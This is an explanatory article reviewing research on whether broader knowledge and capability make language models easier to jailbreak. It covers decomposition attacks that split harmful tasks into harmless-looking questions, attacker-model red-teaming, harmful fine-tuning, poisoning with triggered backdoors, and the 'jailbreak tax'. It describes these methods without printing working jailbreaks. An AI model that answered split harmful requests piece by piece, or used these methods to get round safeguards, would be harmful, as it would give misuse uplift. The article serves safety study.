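# Does broader knowledge make a language model's safeguards easier to get around?

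## What would it mean for broad knowledge to weaken a model's safeguards?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from an enormous amount of it. Companies that offer these models to the public use safeguards to try to keep them from helping people do harm. They train the model to decline harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model writes back, and monitor accounts for misuse. Most of these safeguards judge a single request or conversation at a time. But some of what a model could contribute to a harmful project is ordinary information, and a model that holds more information can contribute more of it. This leads to the worry that safeguards become easier to get around as models learn more.

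A surprise party illustrates the difficulty. Anna is planning one for Ben in a town with twelve restaurants. She has told Carla which one she booked, and Carla has promised not to tell Ben where the party is. Ben suspects something, but instead of asking where it is, he asks Carla whether he will be able to park on Saturday, how late the kitchen stays open and whether the menu has vegetarian dishes. Carla sees no harm in answering. Five of the twelve restaurants have parking, two of those five keep the kitchen open until eleven, and one of those two serves vegetarian food. Ben now knows where the party is, although Carla has technically kept her promise. American intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that reveal nothing individually can reveal a secret when someone combines them.

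In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) wrote meeting transcripts in which colleagues discussed a secret, such as a birthday surprise or a health problem, about someone who joined later. They then asked models to write summaries and task lists from the transcripts. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, leading models at the time, revealed the secret in 39% and 57% of cases. In another part of the test, the researchers counted a reply as a leak if a second model could work out from it alone whom the secret concerned. This definition covers replies that never give the person's name, which a check for forbidden words would miss.

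Unlike Carla, who knew the one secret she had to keep, a language model's developers have no complete list of the information their model contains.

### Holding knowledge and withholding it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This stage gives the model its broad base of information. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves.

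Facts enter a model's parameters gradually. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training text of OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and measured the probability it then assigned to the correct words. That probability jumped each time a fact appeared, then fell until the fact appeared again. Knowledge built up because the gains from repeated exposure outweighed the forgetting in between.

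Size matters as well as repetition. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than fifty, and checked almost 9,000 of the references automatically. For 16 of the models they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic occurs in the training data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation. Because the two terms are added, a larger size can make up for a topic's rarity, so larger models can recall more obscure information. This presumably includes specialist knowledge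 with harmful uses, but the study tested only recall of references, not of hazardous information.

Refusal training is part of post-training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that refusal training usually treats every request as either safe or unsafe, and teaches the model to comply fully with safe requests and decline unsafe ones. This changes how the model responds to a request, but need not remove anything the model learned earlier. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the company's refusal-trained model o3 two requests for exactly the same information, one worded more suspiciously. The model declined the suspicious request and answered the other in full, so it had the information even when it refused.

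The gap between what a model knows and what it will say also makes its knowledge hard to measure. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models up to 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Li warns that the results for heavily safety-tuned models are only lower bounds, because refusals can hide tens of percentage points of what those models could otherwise answer. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of ignorance. Carla didn't name the restaurant because she had promised not to, but she could still have let it slip because Anna had told her about the party.

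OpenAI has since moved from judging the request to judging the answer. Yuan and colleagues propose a training method that gives each answer a reward of h × s, where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A helpful answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, while a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail can still earn a fairly high reward. They found that this made models safer on requests whose purpose was unclear. But the reward still depends on a single request and its answer, and each of Carla's three answers would have earned the maximum reward.

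### Jailbreaks, split requests, dual-use knowledge and WMDP

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Developers train their models against the jailbreaks they know of, and attackers look for new ones.

In a decomposition attack, a person splits a harmful task into separate questions that each look harmless. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an adversary who tries to force a forbidden output from one who tries to infer a forbidden conclusion. It measures the second adversary's progress by how much the model's answers raise confidence in that conclusion. The model being questioned, called the target model, may never produce a sentence that breaks a rule.

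Much of biology and computer security is dual-use knowledge, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A developer who blocked all of it would turn away students, doctors and the people who defend computer networks. The wording of a request often doesn't show its purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models with sets of requests that keep the task roughly the same while the apparent intent varies from benign to ambiguous to malicious. The paper justifies this design by arguing that a choice between refusing and complying is too coarse for the ambiguous requests.

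WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test that many studies use to measure hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but the set in later use has 3,668, according to a revision of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023). The test is a proxy because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would have revealed it. Specialists wrote questions about things that lie near hazardous knowledge, lead up to it or form part of it, and they removed sensitive material.

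### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that broad knowledge weakens safeguards may mean any of the following:

1. More capable models are easier to jailbreak.
2. A failure matters more when the model is more capable.
3. Harmless answers from a more knowledgeable model add up to more.
4. Removing the knowledge solves the problem.

To find out whether more capable models are easier to jailbreak, researchers would try the same attacks on models of differing capability and compare how often the attacks succeed. The comparison is fair only if the models have had similar refusal training, which is rarely true of products released years apart.

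Failures can do more harm even as they become less frequent. In an invented example, an older model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests, but only a tenth of its answers are accurate enough to use, which makes two usable answers. A newer model complies with 5 of the 100, and four fifths of its answers are usable, which makes four. The newer model would look safer by attack success rate alone, although it gives twice as many usable answers.

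The claim about harmless answers could hold even for a model that nobody could jailbreak, because the model might still supply the pieces of something harmful, as Carla did for Ben. The relevant measure is misuse uplift. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares how often a weaker model without safeguards succeeds at harmful tasks with and without the target model's help, and defines uplift as the difference between the two success rates. If the weaker model manages 30% of the tasks alone and 50% with help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The subtraction is needed because success on a task that the weaker model can do alone isn't evidence that the target model added anything. To support the claim, uplift would have to grow with the target model's knowledge while the rest of the set-up stayed the same.

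Li and colleagues argue for removing hazardous knowledge from a model because a model without it cannot supply it, even to someone who has jailbroken the model. A developer can try to produce such a model by unlearning, which changes the model after training, or by data filtering, which takes the material out of the training data beforehand. Either method works only if the knowledge is gone rather than hidden, and if users cannot easily put it back or find it elsewhere. Li and colleagues see unlearning as one part of a larger solution, and they concede that removing dual-use knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

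In the party example, Anna could have kept the restaurant's name from Carla, but she could hardly have kept her from knowing which restaurants in town have parking. Without that kind of knowledge, Carla couldn't help anyone looking for dinner. Similarly, if the pieces of a harmful answer are ordinary facts, a developer who removes the answer leaves the pieces in place. Only evidence can settle whether dangerous tasks are like this or depend on a few specialised facts that a developer could remove.

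So each claim needs its own evidence. A developer might halve the attack success rate without changing the uplift from harmless answers.

### Knowledge and capability

Two of the claims are about capable models and one is about knowledgeable models, which is a different property. Knowledge is the stock of facts a model holds. Bengio and colleagues define capability as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, which is what benchmarks try to measure. A model can hold many facts and still perform tasks poorly.

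Li makes the distinction more technical by dividing a model's parameters, in theory, among stored facts, procedures such as reasoning, and language itself. Better training can fit procedures into fewer parameters, but facts are hard to compress this way. A model can't infer the year a particular sports club was founded from anything else it has learned, so if the year could be any from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about nine bits however good the design. Across 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Li found no detectable tendency for newer models to hold more facts at a given size. By an estimate Li cites, however, capability per parameter has doubled about every three and a half months, so a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion on reasoning tasks. The smaller model should hold far fewer facts, so comparing the two would come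 close to varying knowledge while holding capability constant, although their refusal training would also differ.

Most studies don't isolate the effect of knowledge. They compare large models with small ones, or new ones with old ones, and knowledge and capability rise together. If the larger or newer model reveals more of what it should withhold, the cause may be that it holds more facts, reasons better about the question or follows instructions more closely. Only the first would show that broader knowledge weakened the safeguards.

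WMDP scores do not separate them cleanly either. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions, where blind guessing would get 25%, so they clearly hold much of the tested knowledge. But Li and colleagues caution that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning to combine that knowledge into a working sequence of steps, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that the test does not show whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation. Brown and colleagues compared ten models and found that WMDP biology scores barely tracked the models' general strength in biology. The rank correlation was 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for a harder set of questions they had made themselves. The WMDP correlation may be low partly because the scores crowd near the top of the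 scale.

The test is also a poor measure of safeguards. Brown and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, two models with strong refusal training, answered more than 99.9% of WMDP's questions without refusing. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, either. The evaluation in *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* included an instruction to pick an answer at random whenever a question might touch on something hazardous. This lowered accuracy without removing any knowledge from the model.

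### Who divides, who answers, who combines

In a split task, somebody divides the task into questions, somebody answers them, and somebody combines the answers. Ben divided the task and combined the answers, and Carla answered the questions. With language models, the target model answers the questions, and a person, another model or both may do the dividing and combining. Brown and colleagues study the situation in which the target model is strong and has safeguards, while the attacker's own model is weak and has none.

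Knowledge can help in any of these roles, so it matters whose knowledge a study varies. If Ben had been new in town, Carla's answers would have told him nothing, because he could not have matched them to a restaurant. One answer might have been enough if he had known every kitchen in town, even though Carla knew no more than before. If an experimenter replaces every model in the set-up with a newer one and more tasks succeed, the experimenter can't tell whether the answers got richer or the combining got better. This matters in practice because a provider can restrict what its own model answers but cannot control a model that runs on somebody else's computer. To test whether a more knowledgeable target model reveals more, the experimenter has to keep the dividing and the combining the same and change only the model that answers.

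## Are more capable models easier or harder to jailbreak?

A given jailbreak usually succeeds less often against a more capable model. But there are many exceptions, and the trend reverses for some kinds of attack, most clearly when the attacker can train the model further. More capable models also help attackers, who can use one language model to write jailbreaks for another. So if attackers' models improve just as fast, a company's models may get better at refusing without becoming safer.

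### Models that jailbreak other models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another. The first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (May 2025), covered more than 500 pairs of attacker and target. The later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers more than 600 pairs with 29 targets. The attacker acts as a red-teamer, someone who tests a model's safeguards by trying to break them. It writes a message, receives the target's reply and tries again. The harmful requests were 50 items from HarmBench, a public collection that researchers use to compare attacks.

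The researchers measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects including physics, law, psychology and history. The exam tests knowledge and reasoning together, so the results don't show which of the two matters.

Models with higher scores made better attackers. The correlation between an attacker's score and its success is above 0.88 in the paper's introduction and above 0.84 in its results section, but both figures are high enough to support the same conclusion. Targets with higher scores were also harder to jailbreak, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target's score passed the attacker's.

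### The capability-gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues combine the two findings by predicting success from the gap between attacker and target. They don't simply subtract one exam score from the other, because a rise from 50% to 55% means less than a rise from 94% to 99%, which removes most of the remaining errors. They first convert each score p, written as a fraction, to its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

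The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. An attacker that scores 73% has a gap of about +1 over a target that scores 50%, and so does an attacker that scores 90% against a target that scores 77%. The predicted attack success rate is then

success = σ(k × gap + c)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for recalling scholarly references. The slope k sets how strongly the gap matters, and the constant c sets how often an attacker succeeds against a target of equal capability.

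The median curve across targets has a slope of 1.73 and a constant that the paper gives as −0.79. The sign needs care. With the curve as the first version prints it, a value of −0.79 raises the predicted success, so that c in the formula above is +0.79. Someone who put −0.79 straight into the formula would get much lower predictions:

| Capability gap | Predicted success with c = +0.79 | Predicted success with c = −0.79 |
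|---|---|---|
| +1 (stronger attacker) | 93% | 72% |
| 0 (equal) | 69% | 31% |
| −1 (stronger target) | 28% | 7% |

The higher figures are probably correct. Panfilov and colleagues also list constants for individual targets, and excluding some unusual models, 19 of the 23 are positive, with a median of +1.23. Which figures are correct determines whether an attacker usually beats an equally capable target. The slope is the same either way, with each extra unit of capability gap multiplying the odds of success by about 5.6.

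The curve implies that a model that stays in use for years becomes easier to jailbreak as attacking models improve. Suppose the target scores 70%, and the best attacking model that people can download scores 50%. The gap is −0.85, and the predicted success rate is 34%. Two years later, people can download a model that scores 88%. The gap is now +1.15 and the predicted success rate is 94%, although the target has not changed. Panfilov and colleagues also conclude that increasingly capable open-weight models raise the risk to systems already in use. If the developer replaced the target with one whose logit had risen as much as the attacker's, the prediction would return to 34%.

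These predictions are rough. With only 50 requests per pair, sampling error alone can shift a pair's success rate by up to about 14 percentage points in either direction. Targets also vary widely around the median. The clearest exceptions are four early models from Meta's Llama family, which resisted attacks far better than expected from their exam scores. The most likely explanation is that Meta gave them unusually strict refusal training. If so, a developer can make a fairly weak model hard to jailbreak, and the curve describes how companies happened to train their models in those years. The paper's later version replaces "Laws" in the title with "Trends", which seems to me the right description of the findings.

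### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues expect human red-teamers to become less effective, because models improve every few months while people's abilities change slowly. For a person who would score 90% on the exam, the median curve predicts a success rate of 69% against a model that also scores 90%, 38% against one that scores 95%, and 3% against one that scores 99%. The drop from 38% to 3% is the least reliable part of this prediction, because a few faulty exam questions can shift a score near the top by as much as the gap between 95% and 99%.

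An exam score is also a poor summary of what people can do. Experts can spend weeks on one model, learn from each other's successes and use language models themselves. The curve comes from contests between models, so applying it to people assumes that an exam score means the same thing for both.

Evidence from human testers fits the direction of the forecast. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, the time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. According to Computer Weekly, it rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. But the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also tested the systems with their safeguards in place, so better safeguards alone could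 explain the extra time.

### Social-science scores and attacking skill

Panfilov and colleagues also found that an attacking model's MMLU-Pro scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted its success better than its scores in STEM subjects. They take this as a sign that persuasion matters and urge developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

The correlation doesn't show that knowing more facts about people and society makes a model a better attacker. Larger models with better training tend to score higher in every subject, so a model that does well in psychology usually does well in others too. Psychology questions also test how well a model understands a described situation, which matters more for writing persuasive messages than the calculation that many of the physics and mathematics questions need. The social-science score may therefore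 reflect how good a model is with language and people, regardless of which facts it knows.

Even if the facts did help, they would be facts the attacker knows, so the correlation is not evidence about whether broad knowledge weakens the target's safeguards.

### Size without refusal training

In most comparisons, larger models have also had different refusal training, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues avoided this problem by turning language models into classifiers, which sort texts into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. Their attacks added automatically chosen text to an input and succeeded if the model then misclassified a text it had previously classified correctly. One model family they tested, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

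Howe and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't reliably make a model more robust. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

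The researchers then gave the classifiers adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples that attackers have altered. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. The larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but each round took so much more computing power that they used more in total. The larger models also kept more of their protection when the attack changed slightly, but a bigger change defeated models of every size.

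The effort required for attack and defence matters as well as the success rate. For every model size that Howe and colleagues tested, when a defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, an attacker could generally restore the old success rate with less than double the effort. Attackers would therefore gain the advantage if both sides kept doubling their effort. But larger models took more effort to attack in the first place, and the researchers suggest that defenders of sufficiently large models could eventually have the advantage. They are extrapolating from the classifiers they trained to much larger models.

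Howe and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already had safety training. Each larger model resisted harmful requests better than the next smaller one. They attribute this to the safety training, saying that larger models learn more from each example.

### Comparisons within model families

If size by itself has no consistent effect, comparisons within a family should depend on how its developer trained the models. Published results do disagree. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, notes that the makers of HarmBench found no relation between size and resistance within families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pal's own tests, which included much smaller models, showed a steep one. Each of twelve models received 400 harmful requests in plain form, and then the same requests inside jailbreak texts that others had published. The attack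 success rates for eight of them were:

| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
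| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% |

The jailbreaks had a broadly similar effect on the odds of a harmful answer across all twelve models, multiplying them by between 6 and 18. The effect looks far larger for small models when measured in percentage points, partly because they started from higher rates of harmful answers. The smallest Qwen model's rate rose by 59 points, and the largest one's by 11. Most of the large models' advantage was therefore already present without a jailbreak, because they refused plain requests more reliably.

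Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral don't fit the pattern. Phi is about the size of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model but had less than half its success rate. Mixtral did worse than the other large models, perhaps because it was the oldest of the twelve or because it uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it processes.

Pal also lists several reasons for caution. The small models ran in compressed form on a single processor, while the large ones ran on commercial services that may have had filters of their own. The larger models were often newer, and the settings for generating text differed. The program that judged the answers agreed less with a human reviewer on the models that failed most often. To test the effect of this last problem, Pal discounted every incoherent reply. The small models other than Phi still averaged about 40%, and the large ones about 16%, so errors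 in judging are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The type of attack can change which models resist better. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* that GPT-4 Turbo resisted more consistently than the DeepSeek models, which held up better against some automated attacks than against human-written ones. Pal also cites a result that shows the opposite trend from the Qwen and Llama figures. Among models trained to imitate DeepSeek's, one automated attack succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion.

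### Harmful fine-tuning

Some attackers can fine-tune a model as well as send it messages. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples. Developers let customers do this with some models, and anyone with the right hardware can do it with an open-weight model. If some of the examples are harmful, the model may stop refusing harmful requests. This attack changes the model itself, so it isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense. Larger models are generally more vulnerable to it.

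Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful and the rest innocuous. In one experiment, the harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests. Other experiments tested whether models picked up political bias from one-sided articles, or learned to write insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers scored the change in each model's behaviour from 0 to 1.

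After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the harmful behaviour. The relation was statistically significant for dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022). For insecure code, the relation was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.129). For dangerous requests, the estimated coefficient was 0.063 per unit of log model size. If this is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger would have gained about 0.15 more on the scale.

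Part of that gain may reflect better answers instead of weaker refusals. The scoring program rewarded specific, convincing answers as well as compliance, so a large and a small model that had both stopped refusing could still get different scores. Google's Gemma-2 series also showed the opposite trend, as its larger models were less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma-2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, or that how Google trained the series played a part.

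Earlier and later studies partly support the trend. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), corrupted training examples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify texts more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one, but Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least susceptible in a second experiment. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of corrupted examples was enough to corrupt models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though those examples made up a much smaller share of the larger models' training data, which included 20 times as much clean data.

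### Why the direction varies

Larger models tend to learn more from each training example. Howe and colleagues found that the same number of adversarial training examples adds more resistance to jailbreaks in a larger model. An attacker who fine-tunes a larger model may also need fewer harmful examples to undo its refusal training, which Bowen and colleagues offer as one possible explanation for their result. A large model can therefore be harder to jailbreak through messages but easier to corrupt through fine-tuning.

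Attacks that work through messages also differ in what they require of the target. An attacker who uses persuasion or deception has to mislead the target about the purpose of a request, and a more capable model may be better at recognising that purpose. Other attacks depend on the target's abilities. Howe and colleagues note that attacks in which a model learns from examples in its input are often more successful against larger models that can take in longer texts. A small model may be safe from such an attack only because it can't learn from the examples. Automated searches for text that happens to disrupt a model fall between these two kinds of attack, with results that vary by task and model family.

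Refusal training can outweigh all of this. It is the most likely reason the early Llama models were so much more resistant than their capability would suggest, and it may explain why HarmBench found that size made no difference within model families. These studies can show that larger or more capable models often resist better, but none varied knowledge separately, so they don't show whether a model's factual knowledge affects its refusals.

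### Recent models

Newer models have generally resisted jailbreaks better than older ones. *SoK* (2026), a review that tested models released between 2023 and 2025, reported a large improvement in those with recent training in reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average attack success rate, about 17%. OpenAI sold o1-mini as a smaller and cheaper model, so the most resistant models weren't simply the largest.

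Jailbreak resistance doesn't improve with every release. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance rose markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell most of the way back in the next minor version, which capability alone would not predict.

Some of the remaining differences between companies come from safeguards that they could all adopt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) proposes a minimum standard under which no known or easily found jailbreak should reliably produce help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. According to this comparison, developers could meet the standard with defences that several of them already use and have described publicly. A highly capable model without those defences may be easier to jailbreak than a weaker one that has them.

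An attacker who jailbreaks a more capable model may also get more from it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger Claude models lost less of their ability when jailbroken.

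## How much of a model's ability survives a jailbreak?

A jailbreak can get a model to answer, but the answer may be poor. The model may misunderstand the request, leave out steps or get facts wrong that it would normally get right. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. It gives defenders some extra protection, because an attacker who gets past the refusal training may still get a useless answer. But the loss shrinks as models become more capable, and the strongest Claude model in the main study lost little accuracy on single questions.

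### Answers that only look like successes

Many papers on jailbreaks report success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that such figures often count any reply that isn't a refusal. When they tried to reproduce one attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a score that also takes account of what the reply contains:

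score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model declines and 0 if it doesn't. A second model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues compared this score with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Scoring by a simple search for refusal phrases overrated the replies by an average of 0.48 on the same scale, while this score overrated them by an average of 0.01.

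A convincing answer can still be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked answers that four public test sets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. They split each answer into steps, compared each step with web sources, and checked that the steps came in a workable order. On three of the four test sets, between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers failed the check.

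They also collected 154 answers from models that had deliberately answered falsely instead of refusing. The score from Souly and colleagues counted 96% of these as successes. The new method still counted 42%, so it probably misses many plausible errors too, although nobody independently checked that all 154 answers were false.

If a jailbroken model gives a poor answer, it might still be holding back, or the jailbreak might have made it less able to answer. Souly and colleagues separated these explanations with two experiments. They first applied 37 jailbreaks to a model whose makers had removed its refusal training. This model would have answered the harmful requests anyway, so a jailbreak could only change the quality of its answers. They then gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse, with the same jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks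 that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

### Measuring the jailbreak tax

It takes an expert to judge whether a harmful answer is correct, and outside researchers rarely have a version of the model without refusal training for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to decline biology or mathematics questions, then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusal training and reworded school arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs. The rewording alone might have made the problems harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could still solve in that form.

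They define the tax as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered. If a model normally gets 80% right and gets 60% right of the questions it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks. On school mathematics, the jailbreak tax (the share of accuracy lost) ranged from almost nothing to more than 90% for Llama 3.1 70B and reached 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One problem concerned the difference between two workers' earnings from cargo shipments. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms when the cargo was harmless, but when a jailbreak got it to solve the same problem about smuggling, it made a mistake in an intermediate step and answered 7.

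Some jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the models' ability, so refusal training hadn't destroyed it. The loss of ability showed no clear relation to how often a jailbreak succeeded, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the two tended to be related. The loss wasn't consistently larger on harder problems, and it was about as large for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as for the versions with 8 and 70 billion.

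### Smaller losses in more capable Claude models

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about capability. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers also ran Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, which makes the model reason at length before it answers.

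Each model took five multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. The researchers tried ten ways of putting the questions and kept the best score for each jailbreak, so as not to understate what an attacker could obtain. They did the same for the scores without a jailbreak. Averaging their published accuracies over the five tests gives:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Jailbroken accuracy | Absolute loss | Mean relative loss |
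|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 16.0 points | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 12.8 points | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 9.2 points | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 8.9 points | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 84% | 76% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

The absolute loss is the normal accuracy minus the jailbroken accuracy, and the relative loss is that difference divided by the normal accuracy. On the WMDP biology questions, for example, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, an absolute loss of 27.1 points and a relative loss of 33%. A ten-point loss is a fifth of the accuracy of a model that normally scores 50%, but only a ninth for one that normally scores 90%, so the relative loss could shrink just because normal scores had risen. In these results both measures fall, so the trend doesn't depend on which one is used.

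An attacker cares about the accuracy that remains, which neither measure shows directly. One of the five tests covers molecular cloning, the copying of pieces of DNA. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's normal score on this test from 75.8% to 97.0%, and its jailbroken score from 62.7% to 73.2%. The relative loss grew from 17% to 25% even though the jailbroken model became more accurate. This test accounts for two thirds of the absolute loss that remained at maximum thinking. On the other four, the relative loss averaged only 3.5%. The cloning scores are consistent with a test of 33 questions, so changing a few answers would noticeably change the overall average.

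With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The averages also combine jailbreaks with very different effects, some of which lowered even the weaker models' scores very little.

The two studies' findings on capability may differ because they covered different ranges of it. The largest Llama model Nikolić and colleagues tested normally scored 82.8% on WMDP biology, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the Claude study. The tax may start to fall only above that level. The studies also used different jailbreaks and counted failures differently. Zhu and colleagues counted a reply without a usable answer as wrong, while Nikolić and colleagues excluded such replies from the score. Some of Haiku 4.5's loss may therefore come from questions it never properly answered.

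Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for the trend they found. Many of their jailbreaks make the model work out what the question is before answering it, and weaker models often failed at this step. In replies from three of the models on one test, success at working out the question had a correlation of 0.79 with success at answering it.

### Recall and reasoning

Jailbreaks reduced knowledge recall less than reasoning. Across all Claude models, the mean relative loss in accuracy was 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test needs by comparing models' scores when they answered immediately and when they reasoned first. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP biology and about 25 on GPQA Diamond, so the WMDP questions test almost only recall. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost only 2.3%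 of its accuracy on WMDP biology.

The difference remains after a rough correction for lucky guesses. Guessing on a four-option test gets about a quarter of the answers right, which makes the loss of real ability look smaller than it is. Subtracting 25 points from every score raises the losses to about 17% for WMDP biology and 33% for GPQA Diamond, so the loss in recall is still about half the loss on GPQA Diamond.

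The more capable models generally lost more accuracy on the tests that needed more reasoning, while Haiku 4.5 lost much of its accuracy on all five tests. The researchers call the link with reasoning suggestive, because five tests are few and these also differ in subject, length and format. They suggest that the extra work a jailbreak demands may compete with the reasoning a question needs, and that small errors then build up from step to step, but they didn't test this.

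If recall survives a jailbreak almost intact, what an attacker can get depends heavily on what the model knows. An attacker could get more from a model with more dangerous knowledge, even if that knowledge did not make its refusal training more likely to fail. But an attacker could often look up the facts that a model can recall, while help with reasoning may be harder to find elsewhere.

More knowledge can't explain all of the improvement among the Claude models, either. Opus 4.6 has the same parameters, and therefore the same stored facts, at both thinking settings, yet its mean relative loss fell from 11.4% to 7.7% when it thought for longer.

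All of these figures come from testing one developer's models on harmless questions that stand in for harmful ones. Multiple-choice questions also give the model the correct answer as one of the options. An attacker would usually need the model to produce the answer without options to choose from, which could be harder under a jailbreak.

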